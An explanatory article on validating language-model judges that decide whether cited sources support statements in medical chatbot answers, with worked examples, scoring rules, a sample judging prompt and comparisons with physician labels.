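# Using a language model to judge whether cited sources support medical statements, and validating it against physicians

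## What the judge decides, and why physicians check it

Chatbots and clinical search tools now often cite sources for their answers to medical questions, but a cited page may not contain the details attributed to it. Checking every source takes a patient or doctor far longer than reading the answer, so researchers use a second language model, called a judge. The judge receives one statement from the answer and the text of one source, then decides whether the text supports the statement. Because the judge also makes mistakes, careful users compare a sample of its decisions with those of physicians.

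A typical case comes from *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which gave fourteen language models 222 synthetic questions based on American heart and diabetes guidelines and told them to follow each claim with a word-for-word quote. One answer, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, advised counselling a patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, "started from 12 weeks' gestation", to lower her risk of preeclampsia, a pregnancy disorder marked by high blood pressure. The attached quote recommends counselling about aspirin at that dose and for that purpose, but it does not include a week of gestation.

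The passage gives the drug, the dose and the reason for giving it, but not when to start, which a prescriber would also need to know. On a strict reading, it therefore doesn't support the sentence. By that standard, 37.1% of Opus 5's claims passed, although 98.0% of all its claims had a genuine quote. GPT-5 mini had the highest pass rate of the fourteen models, at 78.3%.

Zhang and colleagues had a model search the guideline sections that Opus 5 had received. It found much of the missing evidence, which raised the share of Opus 5's claims with full backing to 85.1%. Because the same statement can fail against a short quote but pass against the whole section, the judge evaluates each statement together with one specific source text.

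### Four questions about a citation

A reader who follows a citation may want to know whether the source exists, whether it is on the right topic, whether it supports the statement, and whether the statement is true. These questions are easy to confuse, and their answers can differ for the same statement.

*Generating Medical Errors* (2024), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, describes such a sentence. GPT-4 with web search recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, a device that sends current through the patient in one direction. The cited source was real, but it covered only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use lower currents, so it did not support the dose. The dose may still be correct, because a text about biphasic devices can neither confirm nor refute it.

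Checking a citation can take more than one judgment. *Prompt matters*, an evaluation of chatbot answers about Peyronie's disease, had two reviewers sort citations by whether the source was real and, separately, by whether it contained the information. One of the four categories was for links that led to a page other than the cited source but still containing the information.

Whether a source supports a statement is a different question from whether the statement is true. In *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education*, Colson and Ballard (2026) point out that a statement can be correct even if the cited article never made it, and that a recommendation can match a guideline that a newer one has replaced. They also distinguish between whether advice is sound in general and whether it suits a particular patient.

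*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) shows how far support and truth can differ in practice. Physicians rated the sources behind a dermatology assistant's answers to exam questions. The assistant was right 92.9% of the time when most raters found at least one supporting source, and 65.8% of the time when they found none. Support is therefore useful evidence that an answer is true, but a poor substitute for checking whether it is. Chanda and colleagues argue that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer, but this seems too strong, because an outdated textbook can support one.

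The SourceCheckup system in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) made this method known in medicine. Patients care about truth, but the paper gives a practical reason for testing support instead. Medical experts may disagree about how far a claim is true, whereas anyone with access to the source can look for the claim in it and then form a view of the source.

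### What counts as support

The standard definition of attribution, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement s, understood as of a time t, is attributable to a set of passages P if and only if a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, s" with a chosen level of confidence.

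In the aspirin case, the test sentence would begin "According to this guideline passage, she should be counselled about aspirin" and go on to mention the twelfth week, where a careful hearer would object. A smaller problem is that the statement has no definite meaning until the reader knows which patient in the question "she" refers to. AIS deals with this by testing a paraphrase that has the same meaning and can be understood on its own, which Rashkin and colleagues call an explicature. The time t matters for a similar reason, since "the current guideline" means different documents in different years.

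The hearer may do some simple reasoning. One example in the AIS paper is the statement that George Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out. The source gives only his date of birth and the album's release date, but that is enough to support the statement. All of the information still had to follow from the source, and raters were told to fail a statement for misleading wording, missing context or a slightly altered detail. They did not assess the quality of the source.

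In medicine, it can be hard to distinguish reasoning from a source from adding to it. Another statement in Zhang and colleagues' study gave the doses of two high-intensity statins and added that they can cut LDL cholesterol by at least 50%. The quoted passage named both drugs and described their effect as "high-intensity", but gave no dose or percentage. It therefore doesn't support those figures under the AIS rule, and the judge in the study gave only partial credit. A cardiologist may still feel that the passage covers the figures, because they can fill them in from memory.

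Pairs that fall short of support do so in different ways:

- **Partial support:** the source establishes some of the statement but not all of it, as with the aspirin quote.
- **Contradiction:** the source conflicts with the statement. Stanford HAI describes an answer in which GPT-4 presented the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction as equally applicable to everyone, with a citation to a source that had found the opposite.
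- **Absence of information:** the source neither establishes the statement nor conflicts with it. The defibrillator page belongs here.

Researchers draw these lines differently, so judges' prompts offer different sets of labels. When a prompt offers only two, a partly supported statement counts as unsupported, because the source must support the whole statement. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, objected to a partial label because its definition can be subjective, and raters may then disagree. They preferred to split the text into pieces that each contain a single fact.

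### The judge and its two errors

A language-model judge is an ordinary language model prompted to decide whether a source supports a statement. The prompt contains the statement, the source text and an instruction that defines the labels. The model outputs a label, sometimes with a reason. It should base the label on the source text alone and ignore medical knowledge from its training.

Many of the answers it examines come from retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and puts the best matches into the prompt of the model that writes the answer. For example, the assistant in Chanda and colleagues' study searched guidelines and a dermatology textbook, then passed the ten highest-ranked passages to the answering model with instructions to use only those passages and list the ones it had used. The answer can still go beyond the passages. When Wu and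 colleagues tested GPT-4 with web search in early 2024, 99% of its links worked, but the sources supported only 69% of its statements.

The judge can make two kinds of error. It makes a *false pass* when it accepts a pair that the physicians labeled unsupported, and a *false alarm* when it rejects a pair that they labeled supported.

A false pass can lead a patient to act on a wrong dose that appears to have been checked. It can also mislead clinicians. Primary care physicians interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* described checking a model's references as a source of security, but that security can be misplaced. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, 46 physicians answered questions alone, then saw an assistant's answer with its sources, rated the sources, and could change their own answers. When the physician had been right and the assistant was wrong,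 physicians who found no source supporting the assistant kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a source supported it kept theirs in 8 of 23.

The numbers are small, and the physicians rated support themselves, so the study cannot establish that apparent support caused them to defer. It also did not include an automated judge. Still, a mark certifying that a citation checks out would presumably make physicians more likely to defer. Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, hypothesize, without data, that citations may act as a "stopping cue" that ends a reader's inquiry when it should prompt one.

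False alarms waste clinicians' time on sources that were fine and can discredit good advice. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians who had started with a wrong answer switched to the assistant's correct one in 93 of 121 cases when they saw support for it, and in 17 of 50 when they did not. Users may also learn to ignore a judge that raises many false alarms.

An evaluator who wants to know how often a system's citations hold up can get the right total from a judge that makes many mistakes. False passes make the system look better than it is and false alarms make it look worse, so the two can cancel. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 statement-source pairs are unsupported, and that the judge wrongly accepts 60 of those and wrongly rejects 60 of the 700 supported pairs. The judge's count of unsupported pairs is still 300, even though 120 of its decisions are wrong. That may be good enough for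 ranking two systems, but not for a patient whose dose was in one of the 60 pairs wrongly accepted.

### History: human raters, classifiers, prompted models

Until 2023, people did most of this checking. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) put 1,450 queries to each of four commercial search engines and had 34 annotators apply the AIS test to the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The engines whose answers seemed more useful tended to have less accurate citations, although a correlation across four engines is weak evidence.

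Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, wrote that human evaluation was expensive and hard to reproduce. Their benchmark, ALCE, instead used an entailment classifier, a model trained to output 1 if one text (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis) and 0 if it does not. ALCE joined all the passages cited for a statement into one premise, used the statement as the hypothesis, and counted the statement as supported if the classifier returned 1.

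ALCE then tested the passages one at a time to find irrelevant citations. A citation was irrelevant if its passage could not support the statement alone and the remaining passages could support it without that passage. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that this rule misses partial support, because φ has no value for it. Suppose that a statement gives the dose and starting week for aspirin, and cites one passage with only the dose and another with both. The rule counts the first citation as irrelevant, although its passage supports half of the statement.

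The other approach was to describe the task to a general-purpose language model in plain words. It appeared in May 2023, the same month as ALCE, so it began more as an alternative to classifiers than as their successor. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested both approaches in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, as part of their AttrScore project. They labelled 242 examples from Microsoft's Bing search chatbot as attributable, contradictory or "extrapolatory", meaning that the source had too little information. GPT-4, given only an instruction, matched 85.1% of the labels. The best of the smaller models they had trained for the task matched 75.2%, and ChatGPT, prompted like GPT-4, matched only 55.0%. Since GPT-4 also powered the Bing chatbot, Yue and colleagues warned that it might have judged the chatbot's answers too leniently.

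FActScore used prompted models to check biographies against Wikipedia. Min and colleagues chose to assess whether Wikipedia supported each fact, not whether the fact was true. ChatGPT, given retrieved Wikipedia passages, judged individual facts more accurately than a smaller model combined with a statistical check. But most of ChatGPT's errors were passing unsupported facts, so it tended to overrate the biographies. The combined method often came closer to the true overall score because its false passes and false failures roughly balanced.

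### Why the labels have to come from physicians

These error patterns came to light only because human labels could be compared with the judge's. A second language model is a weak substitute for human raters because it may make the same mistakes as the first. Trained lay raters are adequate for general text. Rashkin and colleagues used nine full-time annotators, collected five judgments on each item, and let annotators set aside any source that was too hard to understand without expert knowledge. In medicine, that exemption would remove much of the most important material. A lay rater could easily accept the defibrillator page as support, because everyday English gives no indication that "monophasic" and "biphasic" devices need different doses.

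Physicians can make mistakes too. Chanda and colleagues concluded that their physicians could not reliably tell a source on the right disease or drug from one with the specific evidence for the answer, and the statin quote shows how a rater's own knowledge can fill a gap in the text. Studies therefore usually ask several physicians about each pair and decide the final label by majority vote, with further discussion or a ruling where they disagree. The judge is scored against these final labels, called reference labels.

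Such labels are expensive. Min and colleagues paid freelancers 15 to 25 dollars an hour to check biographies, or about 4 dollars per biography, because each contained 26 to 41 facts on average, depending on the model. Physicians cost more, and medical sources take longer to read. The SourceCheckup evaluation covered more than 40,000 pairs, of which physicians reviewed a few hundred. At two minutes a pair, one physician would need over 1,300 hours to label them all and a panel of three would need 4,000 in total, and the models would be out of date by the time they finished.

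## Splitting answers into statements and matching them to sources

The judge model takes one statement and one source text as input, but a chatbot produces a paragraph with links. Software must first split that paragraph into statement-source pairs, and how it does this can greatly change the final support rate.

SourceCheckup shows the usual steps. Wu and colleagues took 400 pages from each of three sources: the Mayo Clinic's website, the physicians' reference UpToDate and the Reddit forum r/AskDocs. GPT-4 wrote one question from each page, and five models answered each of the 1,200 questions in two or three sentences, with web addresses as sources. GPT-4 then split the answers into statements, while ordinary code collected the links and downloaded the pages. The journal version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues,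 2025), covered seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources.

### Splitting the answer

One SourceCheckup answer about haemochromatosis, a disease in which the body stores too much iron, stated that 28.4% of men and 1.2% of women with two copies of the C282Y variant of the HFE gene have documented disease from iron overload. GPT-4 split this sentence into one statement for men and one for women. A source that gives only the men's figure supports the first statement but not the second, whereas it would only partially support the original sentence.

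The splitting prompt requires distinct medical facts, each with enough context to make sense alone, and excludes remarks about the answer's own limitations. Some answers contain no medical facts to check. For example, one model's response to a question about acute bacterial rhinosinusitis was a request for the document the question referred to.

A physician checked how GPT-4 had split the answers to 72 questions into statements. All 330 of GPT-4's statements were present in the answers, and it had missed six others. That is a good result, but the answers were very short and only one physician checked them. The physician also looked only for statements that GPT-4 had added or missed, so the check may not have caught a statement that left out a condition given in the answer.

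Longer, chattier answers are harder to split. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) compared three splitting methods on 300 replies by physicians on r/AskDocs, which a language model had expanded with explanations and sympathetic remarks. The first method was the FActScore prompt, which Min and colleagues had written for biographies. The second was MedScore's own prompt, with instructions and examples for medical text. The third was VeriScore, a model trained to extract only checkable claims. Two annotators reviewed the claims from three of the answers.

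| Splitter | Claims per answer | Valid claims in the reviewed sample | Score against medical texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt | 28.6 | 14 of 75 | 45% |
| MedScore prompt | 13.6 | 28 of 39 | 63% |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 9 of 10 | 65% |

The answers were the same in every row, but their score ranged from 45% to 65% depending on the splitter. When GPT-4o judged the claims from its own knowledge, the range was wider, from 32% to 82%.

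Many of the invalid claims had lost part of their meaning when the answers were split. One reply included the advice that if the tests were rare or uncommon, "they" might recommend a specialist. The FActScore prompt turned the condition into an assertion, "The tests are rare", and produced a separate claim that "they" may recommend a specialist, without the condition or any indication of who "they" are. It also produced near-duplicates, which count one fact several times, and pieces of conversation such as "I spoke to your doctor", which no published source could confirm. VeriScore mostly avoided these faults, but it extracted no claims from 44 of the 300 answers, even though they were rewritten medical advice. Evaluating only the quality of the extracted claims would miss these omissions.

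Judging whole sentences would be simpler than splitting them into single-claim statements, but some sentences assert nothing that can be judged. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) compared sentences with single-claim statements in summaries of hospital stays, which their system checks against the patient's own record instead of cited sources. They had one summary by a clinician and one by a language model for each of 100 patients. In the clinicians' summaries, 19.8% of the sentences asserted nothing that could be judged, compared with 0.4% of the statements that a model extracted from the same text. Clinicians write in fragments and lists, give instructions for later care, and note their doubts as questions. The extracting model rephrased most of this as plain assertions.

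Chatbots usually write complete sentences, and the model-written summaries rarely had this problem. The better reason to split chatbot answers is that one sentence can contain several claims that deserve different verdicts. Across both kinds of summary, Chung and colleagues got 9,108 claims from text containing 4,182 sentences, or about 2.2 claims per sentence.

Splitting can also create nonsensical claims. One model-written summary listed a patient's tests, including a chest X-ray, CT scans and an echocardiogram, and then listed what they had ruled out, including an infection of the heart's lining and orbital cellulitis. From this the model extracted the claim that the echocardiogram showed no evidence of orbital cellulitis, but an echocardiogram is an ultrasound of the heart, and orbital cellulitis is an infection around the eye. The summary didn't state which finding came from which test,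 though a clinician would be able to match them. If a judge rejects the extracted claim, the summary loses credit for a claim it didn't contain. A physician who checks a splitter should therefore look for lost qualifiers and wrong matches as well as missing statements.

### Getting the source text

The next step is to collect the links. SourceCheckup asked each model for a structured list of sources, and if a model didn't produce one, the code searched the answer for text that looked like a web address. Such searches can go wrong. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) describes an evaluation program that mistook a printed journal reference for a link and then failed to download it. Timeouts and limits on the number of requests caused other failures. These failures don't show a fault in the answer, so an evaluator should inspect and retry failed downloads before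 counting them against the model.

SourceCheckup kept only pages that returned status code 200, which means the request succeeded. It converted PDFs to plain text and stripped the code from web pages. Conversion can scramble tables, a particular risk with medical guidelines, which often list doses in them.

A dead link may have once led to a real page, or the model may have made it up. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) distinguishes the two by looking up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. It classifies a link as stale if the archive ever saved the page and as hallucinated if it did not. This test can misclassify a link to a real page as hallucinated if the archive never saved that page. On healthcare questions, 17.4% of the links from Claude Sonnet 4.5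 were dead, compared with 7.1% from GPT-5.1 and 5.3% from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Wu and colleagues had used the same archive in 2024 to check dead links from five models. For each model, it held copies of at most 6.5% of the dead links they sampled, so the models had probably invented most of them. Dead links from newer systems that search the web are more mixed. Rao and colleagues found that 65% of those from OpenAI's deep research agent, which runs many searches to write one long report, had once led to real pages. The reader can't check the source in either case, but an invented link is an error by the answering model, while a stale one may only mean that its search index is out of date.

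Other pages exist but block automated requests, usually with status code 403. Depending on the model, these made up 6.6% to 17.0% of all links in the same study, and most came from academic publishers. When Rao and colleagues opened such pages in a real browser, 99.7% were live. Counting them as dead penalizes answers for citing journals, but excluding them biases the sample towards free websites.

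Paywalls are harder to notice, because a journal's page may load but show only the abstract. The judge may then reject a detail that appears in the full article. Depending on the model, 3.4% to 7.1% of the working links in SourceCheckup led to sites with paywalls. In *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for reports by research agents, the checking model records paywalls, failed requests and human-verification screens as errors, separately from its verdicts on the claims.

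That separation seems worth copying, because a single support rate can mix citations to pages that don't exist with citations to real pages that lack the information. Both problems lowered GPT-4's support rate in SourceCheckup. Without web search, only 69.2% of its links worked, and 42.2% of its statements had support. An evaluator can report the support rate for all statements, which is what a reader would experience, alongside the rate for statements whose sources the software could read.

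### Sources too long to read whole

SourceCheckup dropped any source longer than 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), GPT-4's input limit. This removed only about 1% of the downloaded pages, but full guidelines and textbooks are the most likely to exceed such a limit. The alternative is to split the source into passages, find the ones most relevant to the statement, and show only those to the judge.

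Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, used three models to assess, for 97 clinical trial reports, whether each trial's methods could have biased its results. They then checked whether the report supported each assessment. Their software split the reports into passages of 1,400 characters, with an overlap of 200 so that a fact on a boundary would not be lost. It ranked the passages with BM25, a formula that scores the words a passage shares with the query and gives more weight to rare words, and gave the judge the top five.

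Liang and colleagues gave the judge one passage, then three, then five. The measured support rate rose each time for every group of health outcomes, although the reports and assessments stayed the same. Many assessments probably failed with one passage only because the search had missed the evidence. But the support rate came from the judge's own verdicts, and more text also gives the judge more chances to accept loosely related material as support.

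VeriFact provides firmer evidence, because clinicians labeled its statements. A patient's record is usually too long to show to the judge, so the system searches it for relevant facts. Raising the number of retrieved facts from 5 to 50 brought the judge's verdicts closer to the clinicians' labels, and this number mattered more than any other setting Chung and colleagues varied. Agreement was still rising at 50, the most their hardware allowed. Agreement also improved when the system searched the patient's whole record instead of only the current admission.

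The search method also affects how often the retrieved sources support a statement. In *MedCite*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a system that finds sources for medical statements in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The retrieved papers fully supported 77.5% of the statements with keyword search and 65.9% with search by similarity of meaning. For a statement about the toxin chlorotoxin, the search by meaning returned a paper about calitoxin, a different toxin. Reranking the keyword results by meaning gave about the same support as keywords alone, at 77.8%. VeriFact worked best with a combination of keyword search and search by meaning.

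A judge given only a few passages can miss evidence elsewhere in the source, as happened with Opus 5's short quotes in Zhang and colleagues' study, so it makes sense to rerun rejected pairs with more passages, or with the full source if it fits. Rechecking rejected pairs alone can only raise the support rate, so a sample of accepted pairs should get the same check.

### Choosing which pairs to judge

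An answer with M statements and N sources has M × N statement-source pairs. SourceCheckup checked every pair and counted a statement as supported if at least one source supported it. Wu and colleagues chose this rule because it was often unclear which source belonged to which statement. Some models put a footnote after each statement, while others list their links at the end of a paragraph.

Under this rule, an answer scores well if the evidence is anywhere in its list of sources, even if a footnote points to the wrong one. Irrelevant sources don't lower the score, so a model could raise its score by listing more links. Wu and colleagues therefore separately counted links that supported no statement in the answer. These made up 4.1% of working links from GPT-4 with web search, 43.6% from GPT-4 without search, and 67.8% from Gemini Pro. Each extra source also gives the judge another chance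 to wrongly mark a statement as supported.

The alternative is to use a report's own citations to match sentences to sources. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) does this with a parser for Markdown, the simple markup that chatbots use for headings and links. The parser turns the report into a tree of its parts and finds the citations, including numbered references, footnotes, ordinary links and ranges such as "1–3". It then splits the text into sentences and attaches each citation to its sentence. The parser uses no language model, so the same report always produces the same pairs of sentences and citations.

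Writers often put one citation at the end of several sentences, so the parser applies a closing citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. This works when a paragraph summarizes one article, but it can also attach the article to a general remark or to the writer's own conclusion. *DEER* instead labels each claim by whether its citation is in the same sentence, elsewhere in the same section or paragraph, or in an earlier one. Claims with no identifiable source and claims that need none get separate labels. An evaluator can then compute both a strict score and a more generous one from the same labels.

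Checking a statement against only the source its footnote cites is closer to what a clinician does than checking it against every listed source. A clinician clicks the link next to a dose and looks for the dose. However, the footnote rule fails a statement with a misplaced footnote even if the next source in the list supports it. If an evaluator applies both rules to the same answers, the difference between the two failure rates is the share of statements that fail only because their citations are misplaced.

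Onweller and colleagues used their parser on reports that 14 models wrote in response to 130 general research questions. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. For the topic check, they gave the judge at most 5,000 characters of the page. That is probably enough to identify the topic, but it would be a poor basis for judging support because the relevant result may come much later. For the leading commercial models, over 94% of links worked and over 80% of pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of citations passed the check for factual support.

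Citations were less likely to pass the fact check when the models searched more. When GPT-5.4 could make only two tool calls, such as web searches, 79% of its citations passed, but with 150 calls only 17% did. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. Both models' pass rates for working links and relevant topics stayed above 92%, so an evaluation using only those two checks would have missed the decline. The exact fact-check percentages are less certain, because the researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its verdicts, and because the parser doesn't split compound sentences, so one unsupported detail can fail a sentence whose other details are correct.

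### From verdicts to rates

SourceCheckup summarizes its verdicts in two rates:

*Statement-level support rate* = statements supported by at least one source ÷ all statements

*Response-level support rate* = answers in which every statement is supported ÷ all answers

The response-level rate is stricter because it counts only answers in which every statement is supported, so longer answers have more chances to fail. For GPT-4 with web search, 69% of statements were supported, but only 54.3% of answers were fully supported. If every answer had contained six statements, close to the real average, and the unsupported statements had been spread at random, only about 11% of answers would have been fully supported. The unsupported statements were instead concentrated in certain answers, partly because more than a fifth of the answers had no sources.

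Neither rate gives credit when two sources support a statement only in combination. The measures in MedCite do. Its judge gives a statement s and a source text c a score, Attr(s, c), of 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. For a statement with citations c₁ to cₙ:

*Citation recall* of s = 1 if Attr(s, c₁ to cₙ joined together) = 1, and otherwise 0

*Citation precision* of cᵢ = 1 if Attr(s, cᵢ) > 0, and otherwise 0

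The evaluator averages recall over all statements and precision over all citations. The F₁ score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. A citation that supports half of a statement counts as precise, whereas the ALCE benchmark could count it as irrelevant. Wang and colleagues justify this by noting that partial support is common in medicine. They cite Wührl and colleagues, who found that evidence only partly supported 62.4% of claims in medical fact-checking.

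A made-up answer based on the haemochromatosis example shows how the rules differ. It makes three statements about people with two copies of the C282Y variant and cites two sources. Source A gives only the figure for men, and source B gives only the figure for women.

| Statement | Cites | Support from A | Support from B | Support from A and B joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Of the men, 28.4% have documented disease | A | Full | None | Full |
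| 2. Of the women, 1.2% have documented disease | A | None | Full | Full |
| 3. The disease is over 20 times as common in the men | A, B | Partial | Partial | Full |

SourceCheckup checks all six statement-source pairs. Statement 1 passes because source A supports it. Statement 2 passes because source B supports it, although the statement's footnote points to A. Statement 3 fails because neither source has both figures. The statement-level support rate is therefore 2/3, and the answer as a whole fails.

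MedCite's rule uses only the cited sources. Statement 1 passes, statement 2 fails because A has no figure for women, and statement 3 passes because the two sources together give the ratio. Recall is therefore also 2/3, but a different statement fails. Of the four citations, only the one on statement 2 contributes nothing, so precision is 3/4 and F₁ is about 0.71.

Two other combinations are possible. If the evaluator follows the footnotes and requires a single source to support the whole statement, only statement 1 passes and the rate is 1/3. If the evaluator combines both sources for every statement, all three pass and the rate is 1. The same answer can therefore score 1/3, 2/3 or 1 even if the judge makes no mistakes.

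## Writing the prompt and choosing the judging model

The instructions for judging each statement-source pair can be very short; SourceCheckup's verdict prompt, for example, has three sentences. But the judge applies the same prompt to every pair, so an ambiguity that a physician would resolve without noticing can skew thousands of verdicts in the same direction.

### Two published prompts

Wu and colleagues wrote the SourceCheckup prompt for GPT-4. Another published prompt comes from the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups test their systems on a shared set of questions. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues used it to have GPT-4o check citations in 45 sets of answers to general web queries (*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, 2025).

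| Part of the prompt | SourceCheckup | TREC 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Verify a statement's accuracy against a source text | Evaluate whether a citation supports a statement |
| Definition of support | The source confirms the statement | The statement still holds after the words "according to the citation"; check all of it |
| Use of the source alone | Not mentioned | Answer from the information in the citation |
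| Labels | Found, not found | Full, partial or no support, each with a short definition |
| Reason | Yes, after the verdict | No |
| Output format | JSON, a text format with named fields that software can read | The label and nothing else |

The SourceCheckup prompt uses the word "accuracy", which a model could interpret as truth. It doesn't tell the model to set aside prior knowledge or how to handle partly supported statements. In the aspirin example, a strict reader would answer "not found" because the source doesn't give the starting week, but a model that found the drug, dose and purpose might still answer "found". Wu and colleagues reported results only for this wording, so it is unclear how much these gaps matter.

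The output format also has a weakness, because it puts the verdict before the reason. Language models generate text in order, so GPT-4 produced its label before it wrote any reasoning, and the reason may merely justify that label.

The TREC prompt is closer to the AIS definition, from which it takes the "according to" test. It also warns that fluent answers can contain slight inaccuracies. However, it tells the judge to use its best judgment when unsure, so the results don't show which verdicts the judge was unsure about.

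The definitions of two criteria can also overlap. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) asked models separately whether a page was relevant to a claim and whether it supported the claim's facts. But the relevance prompt also asked whether the page gave supporting information, so the models often disagreed about pages that were on the right topic but had different facts. Six models drafted the study's reference labels, and they disagreed on 378 decisions, 263 of them about relevance.

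### A prompt for one medical pair

The following prompt contains all six parts. The statement and source are made up for illustration.

> Decide whether the source text supports the statement.
>
> The text supports the statement if a careful reader with no other information could establish all of it from the text, including every drug, dose, duration, patient group and condition. Allow synonyms and simple arithmetic. The statement does not have to cover everything in the text.
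>
> Use only the source text, not medical knowledge, even where the statement is clearly true. A detail about another drug or another group of patients does not count.
>
> Choose one label:
> - supported: the text establishes the whole statement
> - partial: the text establishes only some of the statement and conflicts with none of it
> - contradicted: the text conflicts with any part of the statement
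> - absent: the text neither establishes nor conflicts with any part of the statement
> - unreadable: the text is garbled, an error message or a login page
>
> Return one JSON object with these fields in this order: "quotes" (the exact passages that bear on the statement), "missing" (details that the text does not establish), "label".
>
> Statement: Women with uncomplicated cystitis can take nitrofurantoin 100 mg twice daily for five days.
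>
> Source text: Nitrofurantoin for five days is a first-choice treatment for uncomplicated cystitis in women. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole 160/800 mg twice daily for three days is an alternative where local resistance is low.

The expected output is:

```
{
  "quotes": ["Nitrofurantoin for five days is a first-choice treatment for uncomplicated cystitis in women."],
  "missing": ["the dose of 100 mg twice daily"],
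  "label": "partial"
}
```

This pair is harder to judge than it looks because a model probably knows the statement's standard dose from training, and the words "twice daily" do appear in the source, but for the other drug. The rule about other drugs and patients is similar to one in the prompt for Med-V1, a medical checker, which told the model to give a neutral score if the article covered different subjects, treatments or measurements from the claim (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026).

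Ordinary code can confirm that each quote appears word for word in the source. This catches invented quotes, but a genuine quote may still fail to support the statement, as the one about aspirin did.

### How many labels to offer

Published judges use two, three or five labels, and labels with similar names can mean different things. TREC's "partial support" means that the source covers only part of the statement. On Jin and colleagues' scale, which runs from −2 (strong contradiction) to +2 (strong agreement), +1 is "partial agreement" and means that the support is indirect or tentative. Chung and colleagues' VeriFact, which checks hospital summaries against patient records, uses "supported", "not supported" and "not addressed". Its "not supported" label includes both contradictions and partly supported statements.

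Finer scales carry more information, but people apply them less consistently. Three annotators with biomedical training scored 100 of Jin and colleagues' pairs on the five-point scale, then agreed on a consensus score for each. Their first scores matched the consensus on 54, 57 and 69 pairs. Grouping the scores into negative, neutral and positive raised the matches to 73, 75 and 78. Merging VeriFact's two negative labels raised its agreement with clinicians by 10 to 15 percentage points on summaries that clinicians wrote.

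Part of these gains is automatic, because merging labels can never create a new disagreement. Merging labels after the model has judged also differs from offering it fewer labels. No published experiment seems to vary only the number of labels in a support prompt and score the results against human labels. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) varied the scale, but for rating how positive or toxic a sentence was. Its judges overrated toxicity on a scale from −3 to 3, probably because they treated zero as "neutral" when it was only the midpoint.

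A judging model can also overuse a middle label. In the part of the TREC study where human assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels, GPT-4o chose "partial support" for 36% of pairs, compared with 25% for the assessors, and "no support" for 18%, compared with 35%. Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes chose the middle label when a passage shared the statement's theme but supported none of it. TREC gave half a point for partial support, so these verdicts raised the systems' scores. They would not affect scores under a rule that counts every partly supported statement as unsupported.

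A reasonable compromise is to ask for the finer labels, as the cystitis prompt does, and count only "supported" as a pass. The evaluator can still see whether failures come mostly from missing details or from contradictions, but the main result doesn't depend on that distinction.

### One source at a time, or several together

SourceCheckup and TREC showed the judge one source at a time. Thakur and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4o several passages at once and thought it did worse, but they described this as anecdotal and gave no figures. VeriFact puts up to 50 facts from a patient's record into one prompt, because a single note is rarely enough to judge a claim about a whole hospital stay. No published study seems to compare the two approaches on the same medical statements and sources.

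Judging each source in a separate prompt shows which source supports which statement and gives the judge less text to search. Some sources support a statement only when read together. To credit them, an evaluator could judge each source alone, then combine the sources and rerun only the statements that at least two sources partially supported. This adds little computation but may pass some unsupported statements.

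### Reasons, claim lists and worked examples

Asking the judge for a reason seems to help people check its verdicts more than it improves its accuracy. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) trained a small model that could either reason first or answer directly, and it scored about the same either way. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten models that reason internally before they answer. Lowering the amount of reasoning from medium to low changed neither their accuracy nor the balance of their errors.

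Written reasons can still help reviewers catch wrong verdicts. Jin and colleagues reviewed 100 errors from each of two versions of their checker. In 22 errors from one version and 20 from the other, the model had read the evidence correctly but chosen a label that didn't follow from it. In one case, it wrote that a source didn't directly confirm a claim about febrile seizures and epilepsy, but labeled the claim as supported. A reviewer who saw only the label would have had to read the source to notice the error.

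A prompt can also require the judge to list the claims in an answer and check each one. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared this with a general rubric on three sets of 400 question-answer pairs. On the set where the wrong answers were common misconceptions that contradicted the reference, listing claims did at least as well as the rubric for all four models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 97.5% when listing claims and 94.5% with the rubric. On the other two sets, the flawed answers were accurate but left out half of the reference's content, and listing claims did worse than the rubric, by 7 to 16 points on one set and 2 to 7 on the other.

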